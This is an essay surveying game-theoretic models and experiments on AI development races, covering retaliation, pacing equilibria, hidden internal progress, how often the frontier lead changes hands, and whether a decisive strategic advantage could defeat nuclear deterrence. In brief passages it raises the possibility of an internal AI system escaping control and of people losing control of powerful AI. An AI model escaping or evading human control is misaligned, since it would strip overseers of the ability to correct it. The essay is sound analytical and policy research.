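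Retaliation may also be less believable than the model implies. Abraham and colleagues note that two accelerating states might create more risk than one. In the 10 per cent example, if a second accelerating state added a further loss of more than 34 when AGI arrived, State B would do better to keep to the baseline even after State A had cheated. State A could foresee this and would have little reason to fear retaliation.

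### When one careless round decides the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds the lasting head start into its race. Players need W rounds of safe development to reach a prize B, called AI supremacy, and earn a smaller benefit b in each round. An unsafe player moves s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a setback that wipes out what it has earned. The probability of this setback is r times the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe.

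The players belong to a population (100 players in the main examples) and tend to copy others who are doing better, rather than reasoning ahead as they do in the RAND model. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit-for-tat.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else and the results depend on two thresholds. Two safe players finish together and share the prize, so each averages B/(2W) a round. Two unsafe players also tie but finish s times as fast, so each averages sB/(2W), which it keeps with probability 1 − r. So if r is above 1 − 1/s, each player does better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

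If an unsafe player meets a safe one and avoids a setback, it takes the whole prize, an average of sB/W a round. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a player does better by being safe only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold determines which behaviour tends to spread through the population.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everybody would be better off if all developed safely but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Above 78 per cent, the players' fear of a setback keeps them safe without any rules. Below 33 per cent, speed is better for the players both collectively and individually. This last result counts only the players' own payoffs. Han and colleagues find that it still holds if the players share the setback, but a government regulating AI would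 also have to consider harm to everyone else.

Conditional safety does not shift these thresholds in a short race. An unsafe player gains half a step in the first round. Its conditionally safe opponent retaliates by playing unsafe from the next round until the game ends, but both players then move at the same speed, so the opponent never catches up and loses the prize.

In a very long race, the benefits collected in each round matter more than the prize. In a race of a million steps, safe and conditionally safe players dominate unless the chances of a setback and of being caught are both low. Conditional safety resists unsafe players better than unconditional safety does if unsafe play is rarely caught, but worse if it is often caught, because a player that copies an unsafe opponent risks the same penalty.

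These results support the idea that retaliation works while the prize is small or distant compared with everyday benefits. But a population of a hundred players copying each other is a poor model of two great powers, because Washington has no large group of similar states to observe and imitate.

### Slowing the rival down

A punishment would work better if it took away the cheater's lead. In a later version of the model, described in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues give each round a fixed chance of being the last. They again report that conditional safety does not improve the outcome, contrary to what repeated games usually show. They then add players who always develop safely but slow down an opponent that was unsafe in the previous round, which slows them down too.

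If this punishment is heavy enough to stop both players, nobody reaches the prize. Punishers then prevail over unsafe players throughout the dilemma zone, provided the prize is large. Punishment works because it stops the unsafe player from winning, which copying that player cannot do. Where the risk is low, it can also do harm by preventing fast development that would have left the players better off.

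Han and colleagues also try rewards, in which a safe player speeds up another safe player but slows itself down somewhat. In several scenarios this makes development both safer and faster, without the over-regulation that punishment can cause. Rival states might share safety techniques in this way, although each would worry about helping the other win.

In this model, punishers act safely themselves and attack only in response to unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors might slow each other down for selfish reasons, for example with cyberattacks.

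Such attacks are central to another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). According to its summary, if the United States and China choose only once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when the game is repeated, when AGI breakthroughs could produce "wonder weapons", and when pre-emptive strikes are possible. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

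This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that memory and repetition can support restraint. The findings may differ because the states have different options. In their model, a state controls only its own pace, and its rival can retaliate at full strength in the next round. Sabotage reduces what the rival has. If the damage lasts, each attack also weakens the rival's ability to retaliate, so a state that expects many more rounds has more reason to strike early. This would be the effect Skaperdas and Syropoulos found in conflicts where today's winner is stronger tomorrow.

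Other assumptions, including a known number of rounds, could produce the same result. But both RAND papers treat shared danger as a possible basis for cooperation. The trigger condition represents this danger as c, and a larger c makes restraint easier. According to Root's summary, the danger may need to build up over time before it has this effect.

### How people race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of unknown length on 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. They played in pairs, with each player running a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds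 on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

Players also earned more in each round by developing unsafely. A player earned 2.4 for being unsafe against a safe opponent, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe opponent. At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in it. This risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

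The rules imply that two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. In the two riskier groups, therefore, both players could expect to do much better if both played safe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people who liked risk would make more unsafe choices. But unsafe play was practically the same in both groups, and people's risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The estimates suggest more unsafe play at 10 per cent, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the others had behaved.

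The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. After controlling for a player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of the player being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. Players did retaliate, or at least tried to keep up, as a trigger strategy requires. But in this race, matching an unsafe opponent could not by itself make up the lost half-step.

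The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this effect was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. By contrast, among players who had been unsafe while their opponents were safe, those further ahead were more likely to remain unsafe. Falling behind may well push careful competitors into taking risks, but the experiment doesn't show that it drives unsafe behaviour in general.

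Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. They also warn that the analysis cannot isolate the effect of a player's last move, because that move depends on everything that happened before it.

The larger difficulty in applying the experiment to rival states is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so playing safe did nothing to protect an opponent. The experiment therefore tests whether competition leads people to gamble with their own winnings, and provides less evidence about whether they would hold back to avoid a shared disaster. As in the RAND model, the race also ended by chance, however fast the players moved.

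### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player race and compared 60 records from each model with records from 340 people. The table shows how often they chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
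|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it played differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted very little about what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns, people's races covered all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

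A sentence in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than the rules of the game did. In the models tested with a full range of descriptions, describing the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, the risk preferences people showed before the race made almost no difference to how they played.

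A model that makes plausible moves may also not understand the race. The researchers checked this in detail for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. A player that can't keep track of who is ahead, or of the consequences of a breach, can't be weighing future retaliation against the prize.

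## Races that never produce a final winner

In the RAND model and in Han and colleagues' races, somebody eventually takes a prize. In a technology market, by contrast, the company with the best product usually earns more while it is ahead, loses part of that income when a rival overtakes it, and can then try to regain the lead. A race between states might work similarly, with a lead bringing income and influence for as long as it lasts. Neither side would then have to fear losing the whole rivalry all at once, but both would still have a reason to hurry.

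### Leaders and followers

In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) models two firms that compete to innovate in a race with no finish line. The state of the race is the number of innovations by which one firm leads the other. Effort raises a firm's chance of innovating but does not guarantee it. The firms use Markov strategies, so each chooses its effort based only on the current lead.

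Hörner finds that the firms generally do not compete hardest when they are level. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting so far ahead that the rival's lead becomes durable. Firms can therefore have a reason to race even without a final prize, because some leads last much longer than others.

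People behave somewhat differently in the laboratory. In the experiment reported in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008), most races of this kind tended towards an entrenched leader, but players invested most when they were close together. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a similar pattern in races with a finishing line, where tied players made the most effort and followers the least. If effort in these experiments is any guide to haste in AI development, evenly matched rivals may be most tempted to cut their precautions.

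Nothing in Hörner's race is dangerous, however, so neither firm has any reason to slow down for safety's sake.

### A threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh add the danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. The safety threshold is the level of the most capable AI that anyone knows how to make safe. It rises at a fixed rate g, less than 1, so a firm developing at full speed will eventually pass it.

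A disaster can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them was above the threshold.

Until then, firm i earns profits at a rate of exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and the smaller parameter β measures how much it loses from its rival's.

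Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and g is 0.5 (invented values), and measure time in years, so that one unit of capability is a year's development at full speed. A firm one unit ahead then earns about 6 per cent more than if the two were level, and its rival earns about 10 per cent less, so the lead is valuable but doesn't shut the rival out.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, or pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed.

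In the pacing profile, two firms that are level develop at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The firm in front either slows down to let the follower catch up or keeps racing, whichever is better for it.

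If both firms race in the example, each firm's profits grow by 4 per cent a year, because it gains 10 points from its own progress and loses 6 to its rival's. If both pace at half that speed, profits grow by 2 per cent a year and there is no risk of disaster. Joint pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points a year, and both firms do at least as well as under joint racing only if the hazard from racing is at least 0.02, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year.

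If the hazard changes during the race, the comparison uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the changing hazard.

An effective hazard of 0.02 is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, but not to stop the firms from racing. Suppose one firm is in front, exactly on the threshold, and expects its rival to race regardless. If it slows to half speed, it gives up 5 points of profit growth a year and gets none of it back, because its rival doesn't slow down, so it will slow only if the hazard is above 0.05. A firm that is level or behind has even less reason to slow down alone, since its racing rival will determine the danger anyway.

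In general, pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium when it is at most (1 − g)α. The table applies these cutoffs to the example. The last column assumes a constant hazard.

| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Only racing | Up to 18% |
| From 0.02 to 0.05 | Both racing and pacing | 18% to 39% |
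| Above 0.05 | Only pacing | More than 39% |

The firms count only their own profits, so the region where they always race includes risks that few others would call low. In the middle region, both would prefer to pace (except at exactly 0.02, where they are indifferent), but they can still race because each expects the other to.

The leader's best choice can depend on these expectations. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.03 and both firms discount the future at 12 per cent a year. The leader is on the threshold, one unit ahead, and its rival would need two years to catch up if the leader slowed to half speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that racing on is worth about 9.1 times the leader's current yearly profit. Letting the rival catch up is worth about 9.5 times that profit if both then pace, but only 8.8 times if the rival keeps racing. So the leader should slow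 down if it trusts the rival to stop at the threshold, and otherwise it should keep its lead.

With these numbers, a leader on the threshold will wait for its rival only if its lead is less than about 1.9 years of full-speed development. Two firms tied above the threshold will pause only if safety will take less than about 2.1 years to catch up with them. A pacing equilibrium may therefore fail to make firms wait or pause if they start too far apart or are already too far past the threshold.

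### What patience and safety research change

Patience helps in the yearly testing game because a patient state cares more about future retaliation, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps because a patient firm cares more about future danger. A race carries the firms further and further above the threshold, so the worst years come later, and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives them little weight.

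Suppose that the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. Firms that discount the future at 30 per cent a year face an effective hazard of about 0.017, and only racing is an equilibrium. At 12 per cent, the effective hazard is about 0.035, and both profiles are equilibria. At 5 per cent (a discount factor of about 0.95), it is about 0.053, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard doesn't grow during the race, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs or the effective hazard.

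Patience can have a less welcome effect in races without a disaster. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019) finds that lower interest rates, which make future profits count for more, can lead market leaders to increase their investment more than followers do. Patience favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the future contains a growing danger as well as growing profits.

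Faster safety research also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, firms that pace give up only half as much growth, and the cutoffs fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.01 and 0.025. Racing becomes safer too, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. In the example with a growing hazard and a discount rate of 12 per cent, the effective hazard falls by about 40 per cent, from 0.035 to 0.021. The cutoffs fall by 50 per cent, so the firms end up closer to the region where only pacing survives.

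Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model, where it only makes risky attempts less likely to go wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also lets a cautious firm progress faster.

### Restraint without punishment

Both profiles use only Markov strategies, a restriction that ruled out retaliation in Stafford and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can still keep each other in check, because a firm that breaks away changes the current position, and its rival responds to the new position.

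Suppose two firms are pacing on the threshold and Firm A speeds up. Firm B is now behind, so it develops at full speed. Catching up increases its profits and adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the firm in front. Firm A therefore can't build up a lead that benefits it. If it keeps going, it gets no more than it would in a joint race, which is less than it got from pacing whenever the effective hazard is above 0.02. Firm B's response doesn't depend on a wish to retaliate, and it would be the same if Firm A had got ahead by luck.

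This makes pacing easier to restart than restraint based on a permanent punishment. After a lapse, the firms can return to pacing as soon as they are level again, without settling who was to blame, as long as they have not gone too far above the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms remember everything. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is still possible if and only if it is at least as good as racing for both firms. A trigger strategy can sustain pacing, but not at any lower level of danger than before. Memory might still help in the middle region, where two futures are possible. A firm's reputation could determine which one occurs by persuading its rival that it will slow down once they are level, but the model doesn't show how firms would form such a reputation.

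Memory can also let firms sustain arrangements that are riskier than pacing. If the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop above the threshold. In the example, this is possible at a discount rate of 5 per cent and a hazard of 0.03. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will come later, so patient firms with good memories might use their trust in each other to take more risk.

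### The most dangerous equilibrium

Memory allows many equilibria, as in the folk theorem, so Fudenberg and Koh also look for results that hold in all of them. They find two such results for firms that start tied at the threshold.

The first concerns low risk. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, they race forever in every equilibrium. The discounting condition is demanding in the example, where the sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard must exceed 0.34. More patient firms still can't sustain permanent pacing at such a low hazard, but the theorem doesn't rule out outcomes between permanent pacing and a permanent race.

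The second result limits the probability of disaster by any given date. It applies when the discount rate is above α and g is above one half. The example would need slightly faster safety progress to meet these conditions. No firm will accept an equilibrium that gives it less than it could secure by itself. A firm can always secure the value of racing, and it can sometimes secure more by pausing. Pausing gives its rival a chance to wait for safety, and because a disaster would ruin the rival too, the rival's self-interest protects the firm that paused.

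Disasters destroy profits, so a very high probability of disaster would leave too little for both firms to get this minimum. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the highest probability that still leaves enough. They deliberately assume that the firms take their risks as late as possible and earn the highest conceivable profits until then, so the result is an upper bound. The probability of disaster in the worst actual equilibrium may be some way below it.

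### Progress that rivals can't see

Everything so far assumes that each firm immediately sees how capable its rival's AI has become. But AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, at which point its rival sees it.

Delay weakens any threat to respond, and here it also lets a cheater build a lead. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gets (1 − g)L ahead, which is half a year's progress in the example if the lag is one year. Its rival then starts to race, but the rival's faster work takes another lag to reach the market. From then on, both advance at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster ends the race.

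The table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium, for the example with a 12 per cent discount rate and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | 4 months |
| 0.025 | 21 months |
| 0.03 | 3.9 years |
| 0.04 | 10 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any |

If a rival takes a few months to notice that a firm has left the threshold, the delay matters a great deal when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing, but very little when the danger is much higher. At 0.05 and above, a firm gains nothing by leaving, even if its rival never responds. Below 0.02, a firm gains by leaving however quickly its rival responds.

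If two firms start level, both racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how short the lag or how great the danger. A firm that expects the other to race can't lower the risk by slowing down, and would only fall behind.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest having an outside evaluator, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company. If the evaluator reports what the company has developed before any release, rivals can respond sooner and racing in secret becomes less attractive.

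The lag could be more dangerous than this model implies. In the model, only deployed AI can cause a disaster, so an unreleased system is harmless however capable it is. If an internal system could escape control or be misused, the danger would begin before anyone outside the company knew there was anything to respond to.

### From firms to states

The players in this model are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. That depends on whether states gain from a lead as firms do, and on whether a disaster would end the race for both countries.

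A state with a lead collects more tax as its companies earn more abroad, and it gains influence over countries that rely on its technology. These benefits grow and shrink with the gap, much like profits in the model. Military benefits fit the model less well. A better targeting system brings in no yearly income, and its value depends on a war or crisis that may never come. A government that is ahead in AI models can also take years to get them into its armed forces, so its lead may be worth much less than a company's lead of the same length.

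States may also care more than firms do about their relative position. In the model, β is then close to α, because a state loses almost as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own. If α stays at 0.10 and β rises from 0.06 to 0.09, the lower cutoff falls from 0.02 to 0.005, while the upper one stays at 0.05. Such rivals lose very little by pacing together, since neither gains much when both advance. But a rival that slows down alone loses as much as before, so they can still be trapped in a race. Bitter rivals would therefore have more to gain from an agreement to pace than friendly ones, provided each could see whether the other was keeping it.

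The second comparison is less favourable. Losing control of a highly capable AI might end the race for everyone, as it does in the model. A lesser disaster, such as a failed weapon or an escaped cyberweapon, would leave both governments in place, and the rivalry would continue.

This can remove the case for pacing. Suppose each disaster halves what both states get from AI from then on, but the race continues and another disaster can follow. A constant hazard of 0.03 discourages racing only as much as a hazard of 0.015 would if disasters were final. That is below the 0.02 threshold for pacing in the original example, so two states would race even though two firms facing the same hazard could have paced.

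The harm may also fall unevenly. If it falls mostly on the state that went too far, that state has more reason to be careful, but its rival may hope for the accident instead of trying to prevent it. In military AI, the state that is behind can cause accidents too. The pacing profile relies on letting a follower race to catch up, on the assumption that its haste endangers nobody. That assumption is hard to accept if the follower is rushing untested drones into service next to the leader's.

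Finally, the firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what AI is safe to build, and each might keep its best safety research secret. A state that believed it was below the threshold could look to its rival as if it had started to race.

### How often the lead changes hands

Recent AI development offers some evidence that leads are getting shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model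 stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models compares individual models, so it counts a change even when a company overtakes itself. This makes the competition look more like a perpetual race in which nobody stays ahead for long. The list begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Google made Gemini and OpenAI made the others, so only two of those four changes moved the lead from one company to another.

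Some changes in the lead may also be too small to mean much. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. But Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The margin of error on each score is more than ten points wide, so the scores can't reliably show which model was better.

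Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent scores are consistent with this. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scores about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

The same period therefore looks like constant overtaking among companies but an unbroken American lead among states. China reaches the same level of capability within months. The American lead is weak evidence about power, because the index doesn't measure how many chips a country has, how widely its armed forces use AI or what a laboratory has not yet released. The steady seven-month gap might also change if AI began to speed up its own development.

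If the index did measure the distance between the two states, pacing would require the United States to slow down once it reached the safety threshold, while China developed at full speed. With safety advancing at half that speed, China would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. In the example with a hazard of 0.03, the leader prefers this to continuing to race, but only if it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level.

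## What a decisive strategic advantage would have to do

No lead settles the rivalry in a race that never ends. Some people, however, expect AI to give the United States or China a decisive strategic advantage, which would settle it for good. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz's essay for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [the leading AI project] to achieve complete world domination".

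### Lesser advantages

World domination is a very high bar. A state can gain a great deal by being first with a technology, for example by setting standards that everyone else has to follow, and still face the same rivals ten years later. Many people mean only this ordinary first-mover advantage when they talk about winning the AI race.

Economic dominance isn't enough for a decisive strategic advantage either. Fearon uses North Korea as his example in a chapter for Perry World House and RAND. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, North Korea can deter an invasion by itself.

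The same example shows the limits of nuclear superiority, which means having more or better nuclear weapons than a rival. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it hasn't been able to use them to depose the Kim family or even stop North Korea from building more weapons.

A state has a monopoly on a weapon if it alone possesses it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb until 1949. A monopoly can be far more frightening than superiority, but it ends when somebody else builds the weapon.

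Mateusz adds that much stronger states have often failed to impose their will on weaker ones. The United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to change a government or help its preferred side win, and Mateusz considers all three wars failures. China is a far stronger opponent than any of those countries. Mateusz therefore separates the claim that some possible AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the effort.

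### Four conditions

To end a great-power rivalry, an AI advantage would have to prevent nuclear retaliation or reduce it to a level that the holder would accept. The holder would have to be willing to use the advantage, and able to do so before the rival caught up or found a defence. The rival would also have to be unable to undo the result later.

Any of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. State A might have a permanent lead in drones and factories, and leaders eager to use it, but it can't safely invade State B if State B can still destroy ten of State A's cities. Or State A might discover how to disable all of State B's missiles but need three years to build the equipment, while State B needs only two to hide new missiles.

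Alternatively, State A might have a working weapon and plenty of time, but its leaders might refuse to kill millions of people. Even if they use the weapon, the victory might not last. The victors of the First World War limited Germany's army to 100,000 men in 1919, and Germany started another world war twenty years later.

If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all four would hold only 41 per cent of the time. The conditions aren't independent, since leaders will be more willing to use a weapon that clearly works and kills few people. But somebody who is fairly confident about each condition should be less confident that all four hold.

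Leaders would probably need a much higher chance of success than 41 per cent before they attacked a nuclear power. If a failed attack is nine times as bad for a state as a successful one is good, attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If failure is 99 times as bad, the chance must be above 99 per cent.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its rivalry with the Soviet Union grew worse during those four years, even though the United States did not face nuclear retaliation, which is now the greatest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage.

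The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. According to declassified US government figures, it had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. As late as 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Even a larger arsenal might not have won a war. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop Soviet troops from advancing quickly into western Europe, so the Soviet Union could still have retaliated with its army.

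Some people still wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

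President Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war against the Soviet Union. The American atomic arsenal was small, the army was rapidly sending its soldiers home, and western Europe would have suffered badly in another war. Many Americans also thought that starting a war would be wrong. Historians can't easily say how much each of these reasons mattered. Officials also expected the American atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The debate over preventive war intensified after the Soviet test, and Truman publicly rejected the idea in September 1950.

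The monopoly didn't give the United States much leverage in peacetime either. The Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. American bombs may have made Stalin more careful, since Soviet forces didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, but he had other reasons to avoid a war.

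The American nuclear monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a reason to end it. As Mateusz points out, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed how powerful the weapon was and prompted the Soviet Union to develop its own. Spies helped, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

AI might give its owner a better chance of a decisive strategic advantage than the atomic bomb did. Bombs were scarce because uranium and plutonium were hard to produce, while a state can copy a trained AI system onto as many suitable chips as it has. A powerful AI system could also help design its successor, which an atomic bomb can't do. And if AI could disarm a rival without killing millions of people, leaders might feel much less moral reluctance to use it.

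In other respects, AI looks less promising than the atomic bomb as a source of decisive advantage. A stolen model is already a working system, whereas anyone who stole a bomb design still had to obtain plutonium. Most importantly, Stalin had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China already has several hundred.

### Why a lead in AI might be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage the "dominance doctrine". The paper draws the doctrine from the writings of several supporters and divides its argument into three steps.

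The argument begins with AI systems taking over most or all of AI research. Progress then no longer depends on the number and ability of human researchers, and better systems produce still better ones. A state that reaches this point slightly before its rivals pulls further and further ahead.

The leading state then uses its AI to develop weapons and expand production. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities such as enormous swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and defences good enough to undermine mutual nuclear deterrence. Finally, the state uses this power, or the threat of it, to shut down everybody else's AI programmes so that no rival can ever catch up.

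Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case early, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote repeatedly. He thinks a lead of only a few months could plausibly be decisive, because a few months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. He also claims that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

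*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues somewhat more cautiously that a country that alone possessed superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the smallpox epidemic that helped the Spanish and the thousands of local allies who fought for them. The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain.

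Both Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hope the winner could avoid a war. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States should offer China a deal once China can see that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the technology's peaceful benefits. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines democracies turning a lead in AI into an "eternal 1991".

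The Soviet collapse in 1991 is a slightly awkward precedent, because the American dominance that followed did not prevent the present rivalry with China. If China kept its government, scientists and nuclear weapons under Aschenbrenner's deal, something would have to stop it from building superintelligence later. The deal therefore depends on inspectors, or on an American lead that never shrinks.

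The doctrine also assumes that the state would control its own AI. Amadori and colleagues explain that many experts who expect equally powerful AI think people would lose control of it, in which case neither state would win. Even if the AI obeyed, it isn't clear that the winning state would stay internally stable.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

The most detailed objections are to the claim that an AI advantage would hold against nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, a state would need either to destroy or disable all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to have a nearly perfect defence against any that remained.

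A first strike would have to destroy submarines, lorries carrying missiles, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker destroys all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, and three survive on average. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, at least one survives about a quarter of the time.

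A single cyberattack on the system that carries launch orders might disable every weapon at once, so the chances of disabling each weapon need not be independent. Fearon replies that states can cut such systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and send orders using random codes printed on paper. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the damage.

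Nobody could rehearse an attack of this kind against the real enemy. An AI system could simulate it thousands of times, but the simulations would depend on guesses about hidden weapons, secret procedures and how people would behave when frightened. Fearon doubts that any system could estimate the chance of success reliably. If leaders need to be 99 per cent sure before they attack, an estimate they can't check won't be of much use.

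His chapter also draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer, however good, could do it in time. An opponent can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

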